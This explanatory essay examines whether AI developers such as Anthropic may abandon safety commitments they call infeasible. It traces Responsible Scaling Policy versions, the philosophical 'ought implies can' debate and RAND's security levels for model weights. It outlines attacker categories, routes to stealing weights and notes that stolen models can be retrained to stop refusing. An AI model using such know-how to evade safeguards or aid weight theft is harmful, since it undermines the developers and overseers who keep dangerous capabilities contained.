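# Infeasible AI safety commitments: when may a developer drop a promise it cannot keep?

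## What did AI developers promise, and which promises are said to be infeasible?

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies building advanced AI about the precautions they will take as their systems grow more capable. Most are conditional. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company will not go ahead until a certain safeguard is in place. Some developers now say that they cannot deliver some of those safeguards, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. One defence of dropping such a promise is that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Critics reply that the company could still have kept most of these promises by pausing.

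Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the main example. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required that a model able to speed up AI progress dramatically have, at minimum, security that would stop state-level attackers from stealing it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a filing that it had met its current threshold for such acceleration. According to the filing, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this judgement on how fast it was progressing overall and on its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed in existing ones.

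If a company cannot build security of that grade before more capable models arrive, it can pause the training or release of those models until the security is ready, carry on and break its promise, or rewrite the promise. Anthropic rewrote its promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made strong security against state-backed thieves a recommendation to the whole industry, one of several that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

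### Weights, thresholds and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it learnt in training, and they are stored in files that someone can copy. Anyone who steals the files can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. This is why so many of the disputed promises concern computer security.

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into deployment standards, which govern how customers and staff use a model, and security standards, which protect its weights. Both came in numbered grades called AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security should also stop organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or the ten or so non-state groups with comparable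 resources. ASL-4 was to protect against state-level theft, but Anthropic never fully defined it.

Version 2.2 had four capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, described in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "effective scaling" means the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

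| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 deployment and security expected, details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
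| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate effective scaling | ASL-4 security at minimum, and probably a written case as well |

In May 2025, at least, Anthropic thought its promise was feasible. It described the required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it had not yet worked out what two of the four rows would involve.

### How Anthropic's policy worked from 2023 to 2025

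Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. The commitment remained in the policy through version 2.2, which describes the procedure in the most detail.

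Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. A new full assessment was triggered by either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of improvements in getting more out of a model after its initial training. The assessment had four parts. Staff had to map how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model and run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They also had to try to draw out those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round.

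Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and make the same upgrade as if the danger had been proven. Anthropic foresaw that for a substantial period it might be unable to rule out a capability that no test had demonstrated.

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and they were not ready, Anthropic had a sequence of fallbacks:

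1. Use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving the weights to an isolated network.
2. If those do not suffice, withdraw the model and put a less capable one in its place. Where security is the problem, delete the weights.
3. In the meantime, train nothing as capable as that model or more so. If a model in training catches up with it, pause the training until ASL-3 security is in place and adequate.

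Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely, and it wrote the sequence only for ASL-3. For models that needed ASL-4, it made two broader commitments. It would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and it would describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it.

Anthropic's commitments also included an escape clause, which allows a developer to relax its safeguards in stated circumstances. The company had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

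### The versions of the policy

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of versions on its policy page, with notes on most of the changes.

- Version 1.0, 19 September 2023: the original policy, with its levels and the commitment to pause.
- Version 2.0, 15 October 2024: separate thresholds and safeguards, a new threshold for AI research, and a written case in place of tests fixed in advance. The old threshold for autonomous replication became a checkpoint that prompted more testing.
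- Version 2.1, 31 March 2025: a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and two AI research thresholds in place of one.
- Version 2.2, 14 May 2025: a wider exclusion from ASL-3 security, which now left out all sophisticated insiders. Before, only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state had fallen outside it.
- Version 3.0, 24 February 2026: a complete rewrite, with Anthropic's own plans on one side and recommendations for the industry on the other.
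- Version 3.1, 2 April 2026: a clearer threshold for automated research, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not oblige it to.
- Version 3.2, 29 April 2026: new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, including the power to request outside review of its risk reports.
- Version 3.3, 26 May 2026: a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
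- Version 3.4, 8 July 2026: the version in force.

Anthropic (2026) last updated the page on 2 December 2026, and version 3.4 was still the current policy there.

The second and third generations differ most clearly at the threshold that Anthropic has just declared met. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), either of two conditions is enough to meet it. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration likely if the trend continues.

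Anthropic recommends that, at that point, every frontier developer should be able to argue strongly that not even users backed by leading states could cause a catastrophe by stealing its weights. That would probably mean SL4, the second-highest grade on a security scale devised by the research institute RAND. Anthropic once promised that a state could not steal its own weights, but its plan for itself now promises only work towards that goal. It will complete "moonshot" research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review.

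Under the new policy, reaching this threshold no longer commits Anthropic to pausing by itself, and the remaining commitments to pause mostly depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match them. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

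Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. Even so, Anthropic writes in its new policy that it will try to avoid weakening these goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them".

### Ruling out a capability

Promises other than security are also in difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Under the policy then in force, failing to rule it out would have had the same consequences as crossing the threshold.

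The later threshold has been no easier to judge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet" on whether the threshold had been crossed. When it is this hard to tell whether a commitment's condition has been met, much depends on the judgement of the company that made it.

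### Other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks similar to Anthropic's. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a model of "High" capability, and also during development for a model of "Critical" capability. It said it might adjust these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made the release of a model at a "critical capability level" depend on a review of its safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under both frameworks, a missing safeguard holds up a release, so a company that cannot build the safeguard can still comply by not releasing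 the model.

### Five meanings of "infeasible"

A company that calls a promise infeasible may mean any of five things, and they do not excuse equally well.

Some promises may be impossible to keep in principle, regardless of money, time or cooperation. A guarantee that nobody will ever jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions) is probably one of them. Anthropic declines to "make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It is probably also impossible to be certain that a model lacks some ability, because testers who fail to draw it out may have missed the right method. Impossibility in principle is a good answer to a promise of certainty, but developers seldom made one. In version 2.2 Anthropic committed to "strong evidence" about what a model could not do, and to showing that attackers were highly unlikely to succeed consistently against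 its deployment safeguards.

A promised act may be possible, but not by the date needed. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use, were not yet good enough for its newest models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company put off public release by six weeks, limited its own employees' use of the model, and might extend the delay in January. Delaying a release because a safeguard isn't ready is how a conditional commitment is supposed to work. But a company may also find out too late that it needed the safeguard. Zinner notes that Anthropic has admitted to failing to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened.

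A company cannot keep some promises without the cooperation of governments or rivals. No single company can keep the total risk from AI low, because that risk also depends on what other developers do. This was Anthropic's main reason for its 2026 policy rewrite. Security against the strongest states may also be infeasible for a company alone, if it would need a government's help to achieve it. A company has more control over the risk from its own models. Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a commitment to bring "our models' absolute risk levels" down to an acceptable point, whatever other developers did.

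Other acts are possible only at ruinous cost. The fallbacks in version 2.2 include deleting model weights, which any company can do, but one that depends on a single leading model might not survive it. Most safeguards cost far less. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security and related tasks, a large but not ruinous share.

Last, a developer may be able to keep a promise only by ceasing to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. A company that would stop under those conditions is able to stop, so "infeasible"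 must refer either to halting the whole field or to a sacrifice that Amodei thinks too great. Amodei does not object to all conditional pauses. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to legislation that would block the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist, and prefers this to limits on computing power. Such legislation would be close to Anthropic's old policy, which applied only to Anthropic.

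### The infeasibility defence

The infeasibility defence is the claim that a developer may drop a safety promise because it cannot keep it. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A developer that cannot do what it promised has no obligation to do it.
2. The developer cannot have the promised safeguard in place when its models reach the capability threshold, and cannot show by tests that they are still below it.
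3. The developer has no other way to keep the promise: either the promise did not allow for a pause, or the developer cannot pause.
4. So the developer cannot keep the promise, and has no obligation to keep it.
5. A developer released in this way owes nobody anything that would forbid it to go ahead without the safeguard.
6. So the developer may drop the promise and go ahead.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, and the other four are premises that someone could reject. Defenders of a rewritten policy often also argue that one developer's pause would leave the world no safer. That may be true, but a promise can be pointless to keep without being impossible to keep, so this claim needs its own argument.

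The defence also depends on "cannot" having the same meaning throughout. Premise 1 is most plausible if "cannot" means strict inability, but premise 3 then looks weak wherever the promise allowed for a pause, because a company can halt its own training runs. If "cannot" also covers heavy burdens and lost ground to competitors, premise 3 becomes much easier to defend, but premise 1 then means that a promise lapses once keeping it becomes burdensome enough. Safety commitments were always likely to become burdensome just when they began to constrain what developers did.

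## Does "ought" imply "can", and does the principle cover promises?

Premise 1 of the infeasibility defence is an old idea. Cicero held that a promise does not bind if it is impossible to keep. Philosophers usually credit the principle to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that "duty commands nothing but what we can do". Kant used it to show that people can do more than they think. He argued that since the moral law commands us to become better people, we must be able to do so. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he imagined a man whose prince threatens him with death unless he gives false evidence against an innocent person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to.

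Kant was sure of the duty and inferred the ability. Someone who pleads inability reasons in the other direction, from "I cannot" to "I need not", and has to prove the inability first. The two inferences are logically equivalent, because if every duty comes with the ability to perform it, someone without the ability has no duty. The philosopher Robert Stern (2004) thinks the usual arguments for the principle that "ought" implies "can" are too weak to justify the modern habit of adjusting right and wrong to fit what people are capable of.

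### What counts as "can", and when

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, gives a careful version of the principle. If a person has an obligation at a given time to do something, then at that same time the person has both the ability and the opportunity to do it. With O for "has an obligation to", C for "can" and t for the time, this is:

O(x, t) → C(x, t), and therefore not-C(x, t) → not-O(x, t).

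Ability here means having the skills, physical capacities and knowledge that the act requires. Opportunity means being in a situation where the person can use them. Even a strong chess player, for example, cannot beat someone who refuses to play. Success doesn't have to be likely. For Vranas, great difficulty or sacrifice doesn't make someone unable to act. People are able to do things they cannot bring themselves to do, such as reaching into a cesspool for a lost wallet, and even things nobody could reasonably expect of them because they would die. On this view, smokers are able to refrain from smoking, since they manage it on aeroplanes, and kleptomaniacs are able to refrain from stealing, since they generally don't steal in front of a police officer.

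Other versions of the principle excuse more people. Ishtiyaque Haji's "moderate" formulation, which *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* discusses, also requires that the person be psychologically able to do the thing and that it not be strictly out of their control. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) replaces "can" with "it is feasible that", and ties feasibility to how likely the person would be to succeed if they tried. Any such test must not be so hard to pass that people escape their duties too easily, or so easy that they have duties that don't help them decide what to do.

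When you are able to do something matters as much as the kind of ability you have. Suppose you have promised to be somewhere this evening, and at noon you miss your flight. According to Vranas, you have no duty in the afternoon to be there, because you can't be. But in the morning you were still able to keep the appointment, so missing the flight doesn't show that you had no duty then.

Vranas's principle covers "pro tanto" obligations, which count in favour of an act but can be outweighed. Liberman (2020) notes that philosophers widely accept that promises create such obligations, so breaking a promise is sometimes permissible. A doctor who misses a promised lunch with a friend to treat an accident victim has a good excuse, but the excuse isn't inability, because the doctor could have gone to lunch.

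Philosophers also disagree about what "implies" means. Mizrahi (2009), in *‘Ought’ Does Not Imply ‘Can’*, distinguishes three readings. If the link is entailment, "she ought to go" cannot be true unless "she can go" is true, just as nobody can be an uncle without being male. If it is presupposition, a claim about what she ought to do is meaningful only if she can do it. Similarly, "Has he stopped smoking?" has no good answer if he never smoked. The weakest reading is conversational implicature, which Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended in 1984. People usually say "you ought to go" to get someone to go. That would be pointless if the person couldn't go, so listeners assume the speaker thinks the person can. But a speaker can cancel the assumption by saying, "You ought to be there by six, though I know you can't be."

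A person who pleads inability needs "ought" to entail or presuppose "can". If "ought" merely suggests "can" in conversation (an implicature), a duty can outlast the ability to perform it. Alex King, in *‘Ought Implies Can’*, rejects both presupposition and implicature, and notes that many people think "ought" is too weak to entail "can" and look to "must" instead.

### The case for the principle

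Vranas derives the principle from three premises:

1. If someone has an obligation to do a thing, they have a reason to do it.
2. If they have a reason to do it, it is one of their potential actions.
3. If it is one of their potential actions, they can do it.

The argument is valid, and the third premise is true by definition. I can imagine lifting a truck with my bare hands, but I can't do it, so Vranas does not count it among my potential actions. The argument's soundness depends mostly on the second premise. Vranas finds this premise nearly tautological, since reasons for action seem to be reasons for potential actions, just as reasons for belief are reasons for potential beliefs, but concedes that it may be more controversial than the principle itself. Someone who already believes that we can have duties we are unable to fulfil has little reason to accept it.

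The best support for the principle comes from what would follow if it were false. If people had reason to do whatever would be good for them, possible or not, then a mother whose baby lay in front of a train would have a reason to run faster than light. Bart Streumer similarly argues that if there were reasons to do the impossible, people alive now would have a reason to travel back in time and prevent slavery. Henne, Semler and colleagues (2019) disagree in *Against Some Recent Arguments for 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*. They say that if a woman called Jane somehow gained the power to go back and prevented slavery, it would be wrong to claim that she acted without a reason. Streumer agrees, but thinks that she would have the reason only once she had the power. I can't see that either side contradicts itself. A critic can accept that there are countless reasons nobody can act on, and the only objection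 is that such "reasons" seem to serve no purpose.

Another argument for the principle is that it makes no sense to advise people to do what they can't. Vranas imagines a student who went to the cinema instead of writing a paper. At 8:57 her professor insists that she still has a duty to hand it in by nine, and she asks how he can advise her to do what he knows she can't. He answers that she had excellent moral advice the day before. Besides, advice is just as useless to someone who can do a thing but refuses to, and nobody concludes that refusing cancels a duty.

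### Two counterexamples

In 1971, Michael Stocker described a man who ought to pick up some broken glass from a path that barefoot children use, but the children lasso him and tie him to a tree. Surely he can protest that they are keeping him from something he ought to be doing, and his protest seems to assume that he still has the duty while he is tied up. A defender of "ought implies can" could reply that he means the duty he had until they tied him up, or that he means only that it would be best if someone removed the glass. "Everyone ought to be happy" is true in this second sense, without giving anyone in particular a duty.

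In Peter Graham's counterexample (2011), a surgeon is about to kill one patient to give the organs to five others, and a compulsion prevents him from stopping himself. Graham thinks that a bystander may use force against him, and that the best explanation is that the surgeon is about to do wrong and so must have a duty to refrain. This seems to me harder to answer than Stocker's case, but another possible explanation is that the patient has a right to live, which others may defend whether or not the attacker is responsible. Vranas similarly discusses an imaginary woman who starts fires uncontrollably when she smells a certain perfume. He argues that she resembles a malfunctioning robot during these fits, and that the concept of obligation doesn't apply to her then.

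### The man who went to the cinema

Sinnott-Armstrong's counterexample is about a promise. At noon Adams promises to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place, knowing that he will miss the meeting, just because he wants to see the film. From five o'clock he cannot keep his promise. If inability cancels duty, Adams seems to have got rid of his duty by going to the cinema.

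Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that at half past five Adams still ought to meet Brown at six. This gives a simple explanation of why Adams is to blame and owes Brown an apology: he had a duty at six and broke it. It also fits how people talk. If Adams called from the foyer, Brown would very likely say, "But you ought to be here by six!"

Vranas is unconvinced that the way people talk counts against the principle. He discusses a man who boards a plane to Seattle half an hour before his nine o'clock wedding in Boston. The bride might say "you ought to be here" as naturally at a minute past nine as before, though by then nobody thinks he still has a duty to arrive by nine. She is probably reproaching him. If he asked her what he should do now, she would tell him to come back as soon as he could; telling him to be back by nine would be very odd.

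Vranas also gives an example meant to show that a duty can expire before its deadline. You have promised to return a friend's rare book by nine this morning, but you lost it yesterday in a distant country. At half past eight you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would please your friend nearly as much. Clearly you ought to buy it and hand it over. If your original duty were still in force, you would have a duty to hand over both copies by nine, and you don't. An opponent might reply that you owe your friend the first copy or, failing that, the second, but never both. I think this reply keeps the argument from being decisive, though it leaves a surviving duty that seems to make little difference to what you should do.

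Another view is that Adams's duty lapsed at five, but he is to blame for missing the meeting because we blame people for the bad results of their blameworthy acts. Critics reply that this reverses the explanation, since going to the cinema was wrong only because it made him miss the meeting.

He broke an earlier duty to avoid doing anything that would make him fail. He had this duty at five because he still had the duty to meet Brown then and could still have kept it. Vranas holds that the man broke the earlier duty even though his duty to meet Brown later lapsed, and tests this view with a version of the story in which the bride rings just after take-off to call off the wedding. The man is then no longer to blame for failing to turn up, since there is no wedding, but he still did wrong by boarding the plane. A view on which the wrong happens only at the deadline has trouble explaining this.

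I find breach of the earlier duty the most convincing explanation of what Adams did wrong, but it works best when a single act breached that duty. If a student wastes a whole term, there may be no single evening off that made the paper impossible. She broke a duty to take reasonable steps in good time, but it may be impossible to say on which day.

Whichever verdict is right, a person who fails to do what they were obliged to do usually has a new duty instead. If thieves steal a debtor's money ten minutes before a loan is due, the debtor has done nothing wrong but still has to repay as soon as possible, perhaps with interest. A person who misses an appointment because of an accident should explain what happened. According to Vranas, duties like these can follow any obligation that ends unfulfilled, whether or not anyone violated it.

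### What people say when researchers ask them

If "ought" entails "can" because of what the words mean, competent speakers should mostly respect the link. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, compare it with the link between "bachelor" and "male". If most people would call someone a bachelor while knowing that she was not male, we would doubt that "bachelor" implied "male". Vranas had already given a partial answer by arguing that links between concepts needn't be obvious, so speakers can miss an implication until someone spells it out.

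Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight online experiments in the United States. In the first, 80 people read that Walter had promised to pick Brown up from the airport, but that either a car accident or clinical depression later left him unable to. They chose among four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". In the accident version, 80% chose "obligated" but "not physically able", compared with the 25% expected by chance. The pattern hardly changed in later experiments, even when the task was impossible for any human. When nobody could have swum fast enough to save a drowning girl, 95% said that the bystander ought to save her but could not.

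Participants judged blame differently from obligation. In the last experiment, 85% of those asked about Walter's obligation said that he had one but was unable to fulfil it, while 97% of those asked about blame said that he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that people accept "blame implies can", and that philosophers may have mistaken this for "ought implies can".

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the wording influenced people's answers. In the story, Walter has a duty and then loses the ability to fulfil it, and "obligated but not able" follows the same order. They repeated the airport story with 123 people in three groups. With the original wording, 88% chose the answer that seemed to contradict the principle. When the statements put the inability first, 47.5% did. When the choice was between "obligated, even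 if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", only 5% chose "obligated". In another study, they asked people who had picked "obligated but not able" whether they meant that Walter was still under the obligation after the accident. Of the 31 who also accepted that he was literally unable, 23 said no.

Kurthy and colleagues then retold four of the original stories with small changes and asked explicitly about the duty "under these circumstances". The percentages below are the shares of people who said the duty remained.

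| Story | Buckwalter and Turri | Kurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walter promises a lift, then has a car accident | 80% | Under 1% (1 of 127) |
| A playground worker sees broken glass, then is paralysed | 88% for "duty", 98% for "ought" | 14% |
| A lifeguard cannot reach both of two drowning swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| A bystander sees a girl drowning, then is paralysed | 88% | 27% |

When the researchers left reasons such as "because he is unable" out of the playground story, 84% still said that the worker had no obligation, compared with 88% when they included them. This suggests that the wording did not lead many people to endorse the principle. Some of the minority who said that a duty remained seem to have had another duty in mind, such as warning the children or at least trying to reach both swimmers. I think the later study is the better guide to these four stories, mainly because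 the researchers followed up by asking people directly what they had meant.

However, the inability was not the person's own fault in any of the four. *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) tested a story much closer to the cinema case. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way. In the other he decides that he doesn't want lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, how far they agreed that at 11:45 Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. 68% disagreed when the car had broken down, while 60% agreed when Adams had stayed at home on purpose. The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) gives the number of participants as 79 and quotes Sinnott-Armstrong,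 one of the researchers, as saying "I think that's the way morality is" in response to the complaint that such a duty would be unfair.

The question names a time, so participants can't easily have had an earlier duty in mind. Kurthy and colleagues object that the story is peculiar and that people may have misread it. They also re-examined the claim that blame rather than ability drives these judgements. In the second experiment, among people who agreed that Adams could not keep his promise, "ought" ratings correlated with blame (0.24) and hardly at all with ability (0.07). But in the third experiment, Kurthy and colleagues found that the ratings correlated with ability too (0.32). All these correlations are modest, and people who had already agreed that Adams couldn't make it had little room to differ about his ability.

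In a larger study, *“Ought Implies Can,” Framing Effects, and “Empirical Refutations”*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi asked 1,070 people about a passenger who keeps a seat when someone on crutches boards a full train. In some versions the passenger was asleep. People still tended to agree that the sleeper ought to give up the seat, with a median of 6 out of 7 when the sleeper was "you" and 5 when it was "Alex". But they also tended to agree that the sleeper *could* give it up (a median of 5), so the scenario is a poor test of whether people accept duties without ability. The researchers conclude that the principle is unintuitive but not that it has been refuted, partly because the answers depended on whose point of view the story took.

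Turri's *How “ought” exceeds but implies “can”* (2017) offers an explanation that could reconcile much of this. "Ought" can describe a person's responsibilities, which may exceed what the person is able to do, or it can encourage the person to act, which is pointless if they can't. Two of the paper's three experiments support the distinction. The cinema case probably depends on it. Most people who say at 11:45 that Adams ought to be at lunch may be holding him responsible, as Vranas's bride does, without supposing that he still has a decision to make. So the surveys don't settle whether his duty has lapsed, but they do suggest that few people would accept inability as an excuse from someone who deliberately caused it.

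### Can anyone promise the impossible?

Adams could have kept his promise when he made it. Julia Driver drew attention in 1983 to promises that the promisor cannot keep at all, with three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Whoever promises to do something thereby has an obligation to do it.
2. Whoever has an obligation to do something can do it.
3. People sometimes make promises that they cannot keep.

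Opponents of "ought implies can" drop the second claim. Anyone who keeps it has to drop or qualify one of the others.

John Searle's account in *Speech Acts* (1969) gives limited support to the idea that a promise of the impossible is not really a promise. For Searle, to promise is to undertake an obligation by saying so in the right circumstances, and a sincere promisor intends to do the act. Nobody can sincerely promise what they believe to be impossible, because they cannot intend to do it. But Searle counts insincere promises as promises too, because the speaker takes responsibility for having the intention. And a person who wrongly thinks the act is possible can promise it sincerely. The third claim therefore holds except when both sides know the act is impossible. For example, if I tell you that I will swim the Atlantic this afternoon, you have no assurance and I have made no promise.

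T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), traces the duty to keep a promise to the assurance it gives. If I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, and we both understand this, then I must do it unless you release me or I have some special justification. If "ought" implies "can", I cannot have this duty when the act is impossible. But Scanlon also thinks that people must take due care not to create false expectations that will cause others serious loss, and must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss if they have created them. Taking care and giving a warning are usually possible even when the promised act is not. On this account, someone who promises the impossible still has these duties, though not a duty to do what they promised.

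How badly the promisor has behaved then depends on what they knew. A borrower who promises to repay, knowing he can't, has lied. One who never checked his accounts has been careless. A borrower who had good reason to expect the money did nothing wrong by promising, but he should tell the lender as soon as he learns it isn't coming.

Some promises are guarantees. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes pointed out in *The Common Law* (1881) that a person could bind himself by promising that it would rain tomorrow. He cannot control the weather, but he accepts the risk and must pay if it stays dry. Such a guarantee is consistent with "ought implies can", because he can pay. Whether a given promise was a guarantee, an undertaking to act or only an undertaking to try depends on what the parties understood by it. A promisor who later finds the task impossible has an incentive to remember promising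 only to try.

Conditional promises raise a further problem. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, describes a father, Paul, who has promised his daughter an apartment in Manhattan if she meets a certain condition, but whose gambling has left him unable to buy one. Vranas holds that Paul now has no obligation to buy the apartment, because he can't. Paul still has a lot to answer for, as Adams does.

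### What inability excuses

If the strict version of the principle is true, a developer that cannot put a promised safeguard in place by tomorrow has no duty to have it in place tomorrow. But this does not excuse a failure to act earlier, when the developer could still have kept the promise. If Anthropic was right in May 2025 to call its promised safeguards achievable, it had a duty then to work towards them, and a developer that invested too little after that would be in much the same position as Adams in his cinema seat. If Anthropic was wrong, it is more like the sincere borrower whose money never comes, and we would need to know how good its reasons were for thinking that it could deliver.

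On Vranas's definition, heavy costs and lost ground to competitors don't make a developer unable to keep a promise. The developer can still argue that they outweigh the promise, but then it has to weigh them against the interests of the people who relied on that promise, and "ought implies can" doesn't help with that.

Premise 5 of the infeasibility defence gets even less support. When one duty lapses, it doesn't follow that everything else becomes permissible. The person who lost the rare book still has to buy the other copy, and a developer that cannot build a safeguard may still have a duty not to build the model that needs it. Vranas proposes a different test for conditional obligations, based on whether the person can avoid violating them. A developer that promised never to train a certain kind of model without a certain safeguard can pass that test by not training the model, even if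 it cannot build the safeguard.

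## Can a developer protect its model weights from the strongest state attackers?

Premise 2 of the infeasibility defence is partly the factual claim that the developer cannot have the promised safeguard ready when its models need it. For protection against state thieves, the main evidence is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which examines who might steal an advanced model's weights and what it would take to stop them. The study describes the highest of its five security levels as "currently not possible". Anthropic quoted those words in February 2026 to explain why it was rewriting its policy, but its old promise was probably about the level below, which RAND did not call impossible.

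### Attackers and security levels

Nevo and colleagues classify attacks by how much effort goes into a single operation. An intelligence agency can appear in more than one category because it puts far more effort into its most important targets than into routine ones.

| Kind of attack | Effort, at most | Typical attackers | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
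| Professional but opportunistic | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
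| Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | The strongest states, against a handful of targets | SL5 |

A system reaches a security level if it can probably thwart the kind of attack that level covers, so even SL5 does not guarantee protection. Attackers at SL5 have ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of those at SL4, and they may know techniques years ahead of published research.

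Nevo and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to access the weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the company their co-author Dan Lahav runs. The methods include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, recruiting employees, tampering with hardware before delivery and breaking into the building. The defender has to guard against all of them because an attacker needs only one that works.

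Much of what SL3 requires is good practice, strictly applied. A developer keeps copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, limits the number of people who can reach them, looks out for disloyal employees and hires outsiders to stage realistic attacks. For example, under the controls Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in October 2024, employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and only after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting approval. Anthropic also planned to let only approved software run on staff computers, to plant fake weights as traps and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

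To meet SL4, a developer has to assume the attackers know of software flaws nobody else has found and may have recruited an insider. It needs several independent barriers, fewer points of access to the weights, and closer control over suppliers. One useful technique is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted in memory even while a program is using it.

SL5 calls for security measures that were not fully developed when RAND published its study. Nevo and colleagues recommended work on completely isolated networks for training and research, hardware that would run a model without exposing its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights.

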